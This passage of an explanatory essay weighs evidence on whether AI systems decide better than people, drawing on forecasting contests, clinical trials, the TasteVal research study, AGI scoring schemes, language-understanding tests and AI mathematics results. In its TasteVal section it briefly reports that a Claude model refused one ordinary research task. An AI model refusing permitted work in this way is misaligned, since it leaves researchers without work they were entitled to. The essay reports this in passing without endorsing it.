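Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the markets. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of 527 forecasters had done better than the price. Of these, 442 had done worse, and none had demonstrably done better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters exactly as good as the market would seem to beat it by luck at the usual 5% threshold. The superforecasters'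 median didn't demonstrably beat the price either. The market questions therefore cannot show whether people or machines have better judgement of their own.

Good Judgment offers interest-rate decisions as evidence that superforecasters do better than machines. In a *Financial Times* test on decisions of the US central bank, an AI system did no better than the market, whose forecasts it relied on heavily. Superforecasters had put the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the market forecast was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. This is weak evidence, because a forecast in the low 90s was hardly wrong and the company chose the example itself.

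Its complaint about the questions is stronger. Many concern sport, weather or finance, where data are plentiful and the answer comes soon. Decision-makers often ask about new situations with little data and distant outcomes, and neither Metaculus nor ForecastBench has shown that machines match the best people on such questions. On short-term questions with clear answers, the best AI teams and the best human teams are about equally accurate, and the AI is far cheaper. Alexander estimates that a superforecasting team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks.

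### People and machines deciding together

Good Judgment recommends combining superforecasters with AI, and Meehl's broken-leg example suggests why that should work. The machine would handle the routine cases, and the person would step in when they had information the machine lacked.

Earlier experiments mostly did not support this hope. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. Adding AI tended to help when people were the better of the two, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

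Letting people overrule a machine improves decisions only if they are right more often than the machine in the cases where they overrule it. People have trouble recognising when the machine is wrong. They overrule it because of details that matter less than they think, and they also accept some of its real mistakes.

Two later randomised trials with doctors had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors who worked without it. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how to treat patients. GPT-4 raised the average score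 from about 36% to 43%, but doctors who used it did no better than GPT-4 alone.

GPT-4 is now an old model. As machines improve, the cases in which a person should overrule them become rarer and harder to spot, unless the person has information the machine lacks. A doctor working from a written case has no such information, because the machine is given the same text. At a bedside, the doctor may notice something that nobody has written down.

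### Choosing experiments

Forecasters usually can't influence the events they predict. Researchers also have to decide what to try next, and a bad choice wastes time and computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models make such choices in AI research.

The study compared AI models with human experts on eight research tasks written for it, such as selecting training data for a language model, each scored numerically. The model or person under test proposed one experiment at a time, and a separate AI programmer carried it out and reported back, so coding skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They studied the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and were not allowed AI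 help with their choices. At least two of them attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

The main measure was the computing time needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model 10, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result.

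The comparison if anything favoured the people, because only the best human attempt on each task counted, while a model's result was an average over six attempts. The wide interval comes mostly from large differences between tasks. Researchers in real laboratories work with many more chips at once, so the exact figure may not apply to them.

The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

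The models also depended on having a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the model no longer knew how its work would be scored and had to devise its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, that drop could be due to chance, and the experts, who never tried the harder version, might have done worse on it too. Most real research resembles the harder version, because nobody gives researchers a reliable running score.

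### Decisions without an agreed score

In all these contests, people agreed beforehand on what would count as success, and the result later showed who had done better. AI's recent successes in mathematics are similar, since a proof can be checked. Researchers choose such tasks because they can score them, so we can infer little from this record about whether machines are better or worse than people at other decisions.

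When no outcome is available, researchers often use expert opinion as the standard. In Anthropic's AI Safety Taste Evaluation (TASTE), a model is given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and Anthropic's estimate of 77% for another human researcher. The models are clearly behind on this measure, but it could never show them to be better than the researchers, because a model that rejected the preferred proposal over a flaw every researcher had missed would lose a point.

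*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A study's design can be judged by whether it would answer the question, but the question's worth depends on what people want to know.

Some decisions are hard to score because we can observe only what happened after the option someone chose. Choosing well between two actions requires forecasting the results of each, and Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the abilities that nobody has yet tested well in AI. If a central bank raises interest rates, no one can observe what would have happened if it had left them alone. The bail researchers got around this problem because hundreds of thousands of similar cases had gone to judges of different leniency. Central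 banks don't have a comparable set of cases, and neither do governments deciding whether to go to war. A machine might still make such decisions better than people, but showing that would take a long record of its decisions.

Disagreement about the goal is a different difficulty, which more data cannot remove. In New York, the program could have jailed 264 people, as many as the judges did, and had 84 failures to appear, or jailed 153 people and had 112. The first option jails about four more people for each failure to appear that it prevents. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether that is fair or cruel, and so about which option is better.

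Both would still prefer either option to what the judges did, because each improves one result without worsening the other. Better predictions can therefore improve a decision even when people disagree about its goal, as long as there is an option that every side prefers to the present one. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the program's gains worsened other results that judges might care about, such as violent crime and racial disparities, and found that it could do better than the judges on those too.

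Once no option remains that would benefit both sides, any further gain for one is a loss for the other. A machine can identify the policy that best serves each side's goal, and may do so more accurately than any human adviser. But one decision is better than another only relative to an objective, and here people disagree about the objective. For instance, two people could accept all of the machine's forecasts about bail and still vote for different policies.

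## Which abilities were said to be missing, and do machines now understand language?

General-purpose AI would need abilities that a program for bail decisions or Go does not need. Russell and several other researchers have listed the ones they thought machines lacked. Their lists are relevant to when AI might make better decisions than people, as well as whether it will, because Russell gives no date on the grounds that he thinks these abilities depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

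### Russell's list

In *Human Compatible*, Russell described four abilities that still needed conceptual breakthroughs:

- understanding language, including the common sense that this takes
- cumulative learning, which means using concepts and theories already acquired to learn new ones
- discovering high-level actions, such as "apply for a visa", so that a planner can treat millions of small steps as one
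- managing one's own thinking, by choosing what to think about and for how long

To arrive at his list, Russell imagined AI's leading experts pooling their best ideas, with unlimited resources, to build one human-level system. He thought it would fail in the real world because it would not understand what was going on, foresee the results of its actions or know what people wanted. The four breakthroughs are the advances he thought would fix these problems.

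Russell described the list slightly differently in an interview from about the same time, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. There he asked for "real, rather than superficial" understanding of language, and described the third ability as reasoning and planning over long time scales. In the book, he says more specifically that AI already has algorithms that plan well once somebody supplies the high-level actions, and that the missing ability is discovering those actions. He ranks this ability as the most important of the four in both versions. In *If We Succeed*, he mentioned language, long-term decisions and the cumulative use of knowledge, but not the fourth ability, managing one's own thinking. He offered these only as examples, so he had not necessarily changed his mind about the fourth.

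Russell wrote that there might be more problems beyond those on the list, "but not very many more", and that the only way to be sure was to build the system and see.

### Other lists

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued that machines lacked young children's grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals. They argued that machines also lacked the human way of learning, which needs few examples because it builds causal models out of reusable parts. One deep-learning program practised the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours and still played far worse than a person who had practised for two. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the AI researcher Joscha Bach makes a similar complaint about today's language models, saying that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole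 internet.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, named three problems in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Machines had to learn how the world works mainly by watching it, to reason in a way that fits with how neural networks learn, and to plan at several levels of detail. This kind of planning is close to Russell's high-level actions. LeCun did not include language among the three, and Lake and colleagues thought it builds on the abilities in their own list.

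In a newer list, Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind divide general intelligence into ten faculties and propose measuring AI systems against people on each. One is metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which corresponds to Russell's fourth ability.

All the lists include poor learning from experience as a weakness of machines, but they differ on whether language is a separate problem. None of the lists published before 2025 included a score, so readers could not tell how much progress machines had made.

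### A score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors, scores AI in ten domains, which don't include physical skills. The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together across people. Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. The paper describes tasks and gives examples instead of setting fixed questions, and people grade the answers by hand, so two graders may reach different totals.

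| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The official website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026, although both are now old. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which appeared in November, also relies on the original scores.

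A total of 57 does not mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to general-purpose AI. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to the equal weights. Under them, a system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage still earns 9 points for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is also an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, does not allow that. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because one score is 0. If its memory storage rose to 1 point out of 10, the arithmetic mean would go from 57% to 58% and the geometric mean from 0% to about 49%. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

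The definition also measures something different from Russell's list. It hardly tests planning in the sense Russell considers most important. Planning is worth 1 point in 100, which GPT-5 earned, and the sample task is to plan a two-week trip to three cities. No domain covers managing one's own thinking. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the definition requires breadth across domains but not the ability to apply a skill under new conditions. A system could therefore score 100% and still lack something Russell thought essential.

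### Can a list of gaps give a date?

Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, tried to base a forecast on the gaps. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sorted them by the size of the advance each would need, from smallest to largest: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough", or a paradigm shift that reshapes the field. An example of a standard breakthrough is the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

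*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* predicted that ordinary engineering would close almost every gap, because scores were already climbing. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against 88.9% for people. On a test of keeping track of the layout of a space shown in a few pictures, the two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. Only long-term memory storage seemed to need a standard breakthrough, since models stop learning once their training ends. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later added a note reporting greater confidence in this forecast because of newer models.

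The forecast can be checked, but it depends heavily on a guess about memory. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would pass 95% in the autumn of 2028, close to Khoja's even-odds date. But both models scored 0 on memory storage, so projecting that score the same way keeps it at 0, which would cap the total at 90%. The date therefore depends on the kind of breakthrough that Russell calls unpredictable, though Khoja thinks researchers already have promising ideas for it.

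When all the gaps will close depends as much on how they are related as on how many there are. Suppose four remain, each with a 50% chance of closing within ten years. If they close independently, the chance that all four close in that time is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and at the same yearly rates it reaches 50% only after about 27 years. If one idea would close all four, the chance reaches 50% after ten years. It is unclear from Russell's list which case applies.

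A low score is a poor guide to how long a gap will last. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When it appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% and people scored 100%, according to *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) explains that the harness behind the higher score let Astra keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. With that harness, the gap closed in under six months, but more than a third of the points depended on keeping the earlier reasoning. The test's makers warn that even a perfect score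 would not prove that a system is AGI.

### Why language came first

Russell put language first because most human knowledge is passed on through it. A machine that really understood language could acquire what more than a hundred billion people had learned, without repeating their work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further in Musser's article and calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. People are different, since some who lose language through brain damage can still play chess and do mathematics.

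In 2019, Russell described a circular problem: reading takes knowledge, and most knowledge comes from reading. NELL, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, was an attempt to overcome this by reading the web and using what it learned to read more. Between 2010 and 2018 it collected over 120 million beliefs but assigned high confidence to only 3% of them. People regularly had to remove errors such as "Nepal is a country also known as United States". Each false belief led to misreadings, which led to more false beliefs.

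Russell used a question from a school science exam to illustrate what real understanding involves. Fourth graders are planning a roller-skate race, and the student must choose the best surface from gravel, sand, blacktop and grass. The student has to realise that people will wear the skates, that they will skate on the surface, and that "best" means best for racing. Russell added that the answer might change if sadistic army trainers were planning the race. A reader who only links "roller-skate" with "blacktop" would give the same answer both times, because noticing what the change does requires picturing the situation.

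Machines passed such exams sooner than the book suggests. In September 2019, a month before it came out, the Allen Institute for AI announced that its system Aristo had scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade science exam. Aristo relied on language models, which learn by predicting missing or upcoming words. This training avoids NELL's downward spiral because it compares each prediction with what a person wrote, rather than with the model's own earlier conclusions.

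### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that such training can never lead to understanding. They define meaning as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of things speakers may intend to communicate, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which e can express i. Understanding e means recovering i. The intention usually concerns something outside language, such as a coconut. A system trained only on text receives expressions without intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn which expressions go with which intentions.

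Their illustration is a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands, each with one stranded person. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one islander replies to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It manages small talk, but then the other islander reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot invent an answer.

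When Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced nonsense. Current chatbots give usable advice, which shows that text can carry much of the knowledge the octopus lacked. Writers have seen bears, and what they write reflects how bears behave. This doesn't refute the story, because the chatbots have read about bears and weapons, while the octopus had heard only two people chatting. Bender and Koller's conclusion also concerns systems trained only on text, and GPT-5 already worked with images and sound too.

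### How a test of common sense fell

In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out the Winograd Schema Challenge, an attempt to test understanding without arguing about its nature. A typical question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Almost all the words stay the same, so counting which words usually occur together should not help.

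The best program at a 2016 contest scored 58%, far below the 90% needed to reach the next round. Three years later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported a language model that scored 90% on the original questions. They had trained it on WinoGrande, their own collection of about 44,000 similar problems.

They also had evidence that systems could get answers right for the wrong reasons. In a sentence about a racing car that passes a school bus because "it" was going fast, a system can pick the racing car just because racing cars are associated with speed. When Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered out problems with such clues, the best methods scored between 59% and 79%, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023, closing most of that gap too. Davis and Morgenstern later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), which accepts that systems had beaten the test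 and warns that a system can pass a test without having the ability it was meant to measure.

### Evidence from inside the models

Right answers alone cannot show whether a model has worked out the situation or picked up on a clue to the answer, so some researchers look at its internal activity. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could still tell from its internal activity which squares held which colour of disc. When they altered that activity to change a disc's colour, the model's next moves became legal for the altered board, so the model was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

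Researchers at Anthropic did something similar with ordinary language in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated an internal representation of Texas, then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not have changed its answer.

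These internal pictures can also be badly wrong. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and nearly every turn it suggested was possible. But the street map implied by its directions contained roads that do not exist, and when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, its accuracy fell to about 67%. Models represent some of what text is about, with an accuracy that varies by subject, so neither "it understands" nor "it only matches patterns" fits all three experiments.

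### Irony, ambiguity and long documents

Irony is a good test of language understanding because the intended meaning differs from the literal one. In a study by James Strachan and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 recognised ironic remarks more reliably than the people who took the same test. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign, which warns against advanced AI, rightly criticises the *New York Times* for still denying in May 2025 that machines could recognise irony.

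Tests with other wordplay showed that the skill could be shallow. In *Pun Unintended* (2025), Alessandro Zangari and colleagues took well-known kinds of pun and replaced the word that had the double meaning. This removed the joke, but models often still explained it, because they were reacting to the familiar form of a pun. On some unfamiliar examples, their accuracy at telling puns from ordinary sentences fell to about 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

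Models also struggled with ambiguous or incomplete instructions. Philippe Laban and colleagues, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), gave models either a full set of instructions at once or the same instructions in pieces over several messages. The models performed 39% worse on average when the instructions came in pieces. They tended to guess the missing details rather than ask or wait for them, and to stick to answers they had given too early.

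Language models can be less accurate on long documents when the question doesn't repeat the document's words. In the *NoLiMa* test (2025), a long text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly with short texts and 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. GPT-5 later received full marks for reading in *A Definition of AGI*, which includes questions about long documents.

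GPT-5, however, scored zero for avoiding made-up facts. According to Khoja and Hiscott, it gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, when it could have answered "I don't know". Anthropic's models gave false answers much less often, which suggests that the problem can be fixed. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, and these figures probably overstate how often today's models fail.

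The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed a harder standard, made up of ten tasks. Two of these are to follow a new film and a new novel well enough to answer questions about the characters' motives, including what the story leaves unsaid. These tasks are much closer to what Russell meant by real understanding than choosing a surface for a roller-skate race is.

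### What kind of understanding decisions need

People who disagree about whether machines understand language often mean different things by "understand". Some mean an ability that shows in behaviour, such as drawing the right conclusions from a text and changing them when a relevant detail changes. By that standard, the best models understand much of ordinary language, though less dependably than their fluency suggests. Others mean grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. A third group means conscious experience, such as the experience of grasping a sentence about rain or of feeling the rain itself.

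Better decisions require behavioural understanding. In expected utility, a text can improve a choice by making the probabilities more accurate or by revealing what the decision-maker wants. A machine that reads "the forecast has been withdrawn" must stop relying on the 60% chance of rain, and one that reads "I don't mind getting wet" must lower the value it assigns to carrying an umbrella. A machine that reliably does both makes better choices, regardless of what is going on inside it.

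How much grounding a decision needs depends on where the relevant information is. Almost everything relevant to a contract dispute may be in writing, but a robot clearing a table has to recognise the glass in front of it and predict what will happen if it lets go. AI models were clearly weak at this in 2025. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models were barely better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible. Models also scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures, so they could often reason about scenes they could not see properly.

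Experience does not appear in the formula. It could still be a useful source of information, because someone who has had a kidney stone knows how bad the pain is. But doctors who have never had one learn this from their patients and prescribe painkillers accordingly. A machine would have to learn it the same way.

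## Can machines build new concepts on old ones?

A machine can learn what people already know by reading, but science also requires new discoveries. Russell put cumulative learning on his list because people make discoveries by building on what they know.

His example in *Human Compatible* is LIGO, a pair of American observatories. In 2015 they made the first direct detection of gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein had predicted a century earlier. Each observatory uses lasers to compare the lengths of two four-kilometre arms. The waves changed those lengths by a few thousandths of the width of a proton.

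Russell argues that no learner could have designed LIGO from raw data alone, because there were no recorded detections to learn from. The designers used general relativity to work out what signal to expect, and the physics of light, mirrors and vibration to work out what might mask it. Those theories depend on older concepts, such as wavelength and acceleration, which people took centuries to develop.

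### How old knowledge saves new examples

Suppose ten switches control a lamp in some unknown way. Each switch can be up or down, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. A rule has to specify for each setting whether the lamp is lit, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Each test of a setting gives one yes-or-no answer, and k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rules. To be sure of finding the right rule among N, a learner therefore needs at least this many tests:

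k ≥ log₂ N

A learner with no prior knowledge has N = 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules to consider and has to try all 1,024 settings, because the results so far reveal nothing about the rest. A learner who knows that only one switch controls the lamp, and that the lamp lights when that switch is up, has only ten possible rules. This learner can find the switch in at most four tests by raising about half of the remaining candidates each time.

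Prior knowledge can also mislead. If the lamp lights whenever an odd number of switches in some group of three are up, no single-switch rule fits, and more tests will not find one that does. The learner needs a new concept, "an odd number of these". There are 1,024 possible groups of switches, including the empty one, so the formula gives a minimum of ten tests. Ten are enough, because the learner can raise each switch on its own and note whether the lamp lights.

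This arithmetic gives the value of a concept to a learner who already has it. Finding the concept is a separate problem.

### A program that built its own library

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, was an explicit method for finding concepts. It solved problems by writing short programs, and it worked in cycles. In each cycle, it first searched for programs that solved as many of its tasks as possible. Then it looked for pieces of code that recurred in the solutions, and added a piece to its library as a new instruction if this shortened the solutions by more than it lengthened the library. Finally, it trained a neural network, partly on problems it had made up, to guess which instructions a new task would need. The next cycle began with the larger library.

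In one experiment, DreamCoder had to express sixty physical laws, starting with a few basic instructions for handling lists of numbers. It first built the operations of vector algebra, then used them to build a general pattern for forces that weaken with the square of distance. It could use that pattern to write both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

New concepts help by shortening the search. With 20 basic instructions, there are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible programs of 30 steps. If ten new instructions reduce the solution to five steps, there are only 30⁵, or about 24 million, programs to search. Each new instruction also adds an option at every step, so a library full of useless concepts would slow the search.

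DreamCoder's programs were small, and people chose its tasks and starting instructions. Most researchers have since turned to language models, which get their concepts from human writing.

### Keeping what was learned

Cumulative learning combines three abilities, and a system can have some without the others: using concepts learned from others, inventing new ones, and keeping what it learns for later work. DreamCoder invented concepts and kept them, but it was given very few to start with. Language models learn an enormous number of existing concepts during training, but they have trouble keeping anything they learn afterward.

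A language model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer usually freezes them before release, so every conversation starts from the same state. The model can still learn within a conversation. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can play it, because the rules are in its context, the text available to it at that moment. In a new conversation, the user has to explain the game again.

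A longer context postpones this loss, but it takes more computation to process, and *NoLiMa* showed that an older model could miss connections in long texts. Many systems therefore let a model write notes to files and read them later. Notes take little computation and people can inspect them, but the model has to recognise what is worth writing down, put it into words and find it again when it is needed. Keeping earlier reasoning can help a great deal without any change to the weights, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

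Continued training changes a model's weights, which can damage what it learned earlier. Suppose a tiny model of café prices has two weights, £1 for coffee and £2 for cake, and correctly gives £3 for both. It then trains on a new fact, that coffee alone costs £2. Training raises the coffee weight to £2, and the model now gives £4 for coffee and cake, though the correct total is still £3. Lowering the cake weight to £1 would have kept both answers right, but training left that weight unchanged because the new example did not involve cake. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training prevents it, but requires repeating more and more old material.

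Research on continual learning looks for ways to add knowledge without this damage. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on older questions. Ordinary training cut its score on those questions by 89%. When training changed only the small part of the model's memory most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

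*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, describes a way to train a model on its own answers. The model first answers with a worked example in its context, and the researchers then train it to give similar answers without the example. Because the answers are its own, its weights need to change less than if it were copying someone else's. In their experiments, one model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

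A short series of skills is still far from a researcher's career, in which every project changes how the next one goes. But knowledge can build up from one model to the next, even if no single model keeps learning once its weights are frozen, because a developer can train its next model on what people and machines have published since the last one. People similarly pass on knowledge through books.

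### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for cumulative learning because most proofs depend on long chains of earlier definitions and theorems. It is also where AI made its most dramatic advances in 2026.

In September, OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found a flow that does. A computer checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step.

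In OpenAI's solution, an outside force pushes the fluid, which the official problem allows. Many mathematicians cared more about the case without a force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper on that case, written with AI's help. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released a numerical calculation on which the argument depends.

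On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and gives a very precise estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to any given number. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all the files compiled and that two independently written checkers found no errors.

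Between these two announcements, on 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Xiaolei Wu says the group theory section included almost all the major open problems in the field. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

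*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

The counts do not support some observers' suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. The share matters here because a machine can sometimes find a counterexample by trying a huge number of candidates, without any new idea, whereas a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases. Some counterexamples are harder to find. Brute search would not have found the Navier–Stokes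 solution, which is a single badly behaved flow.

The AI systems failed on most of the problems they attempted. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000, so it produced results on about 9% of them and full solutions to about 6%. *FrontierMath Erdos*, a smaller controlled test, gave five AI systems the same open problems and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. A list of solved problems is therefore a selected sample, and if AI tends to fail on problems that need new concepts, those problems will mostly be missing from it. These rates do not show that people are better, since people had not solved the problems either.

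### New concepts or new combinations?

In several cases, mathematicians can trace the ideas in AI's proofs to earlier work. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's release. The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, and Sauer had used it in a paper on curvature. Proofs and Prompts records that it appeared in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called both solutions deeply creative.

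The Navier–Stokes result also followed an approach people had already begun. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing flows that blow up under an outside force.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler version of the problem, in which finite number systems replace the ordinary integers. Stepanov's method needs a function that equals zero many times over at the same point, and the integers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising analogy, and Claude proposed getting the same effect by repeatedly applying a known construction, the theta lift, with the number of repetitions growing with the size of the numbers involved. Both Stepanov's method and theta lifts were old, but mathematicians had not combined them in this way.

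Combining old concepts can still count as invention. Every instruction that DreamCoder added to its library was a combination of older ones, and so is most of the vocabulary of mathematics. Acceleration, for example, is the rate of change of velocity, which is itself a rate of change. A combination should count as a new concept if it is useful beyond the problem that produced it, as acceleration was when Newton based his laws of motion on it. Whether a proof contains a new concept therefore depends partly on what people and machines later do with the ideas in it.

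In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry. Within a week, people had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the October papers and expects mathematicians who understand them to do "all sorts of new things".

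The difficulty is understanding AI's results. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians were getting little out of the solution. The mathematician Terence Tao had worried about this in an online post a few days before the announcement (Tao, 2026). He explained that the answer itself would hardly change how engineers or weather forecasters work, since they already know in practice how well their simulations perform. He saw the problem as valuable because it could lead to further advances, and thought a solution generated mainly by AI might spoil it for that purpose.

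Proofs can become easier to use. Rubinstein reports that five days after the Riemann announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. DreamCoder also found its concepts by making solutions shorter. But removing repetition can shorten computer-written code, so the shorter proof is not in itself evidence of a new mathematical idea.

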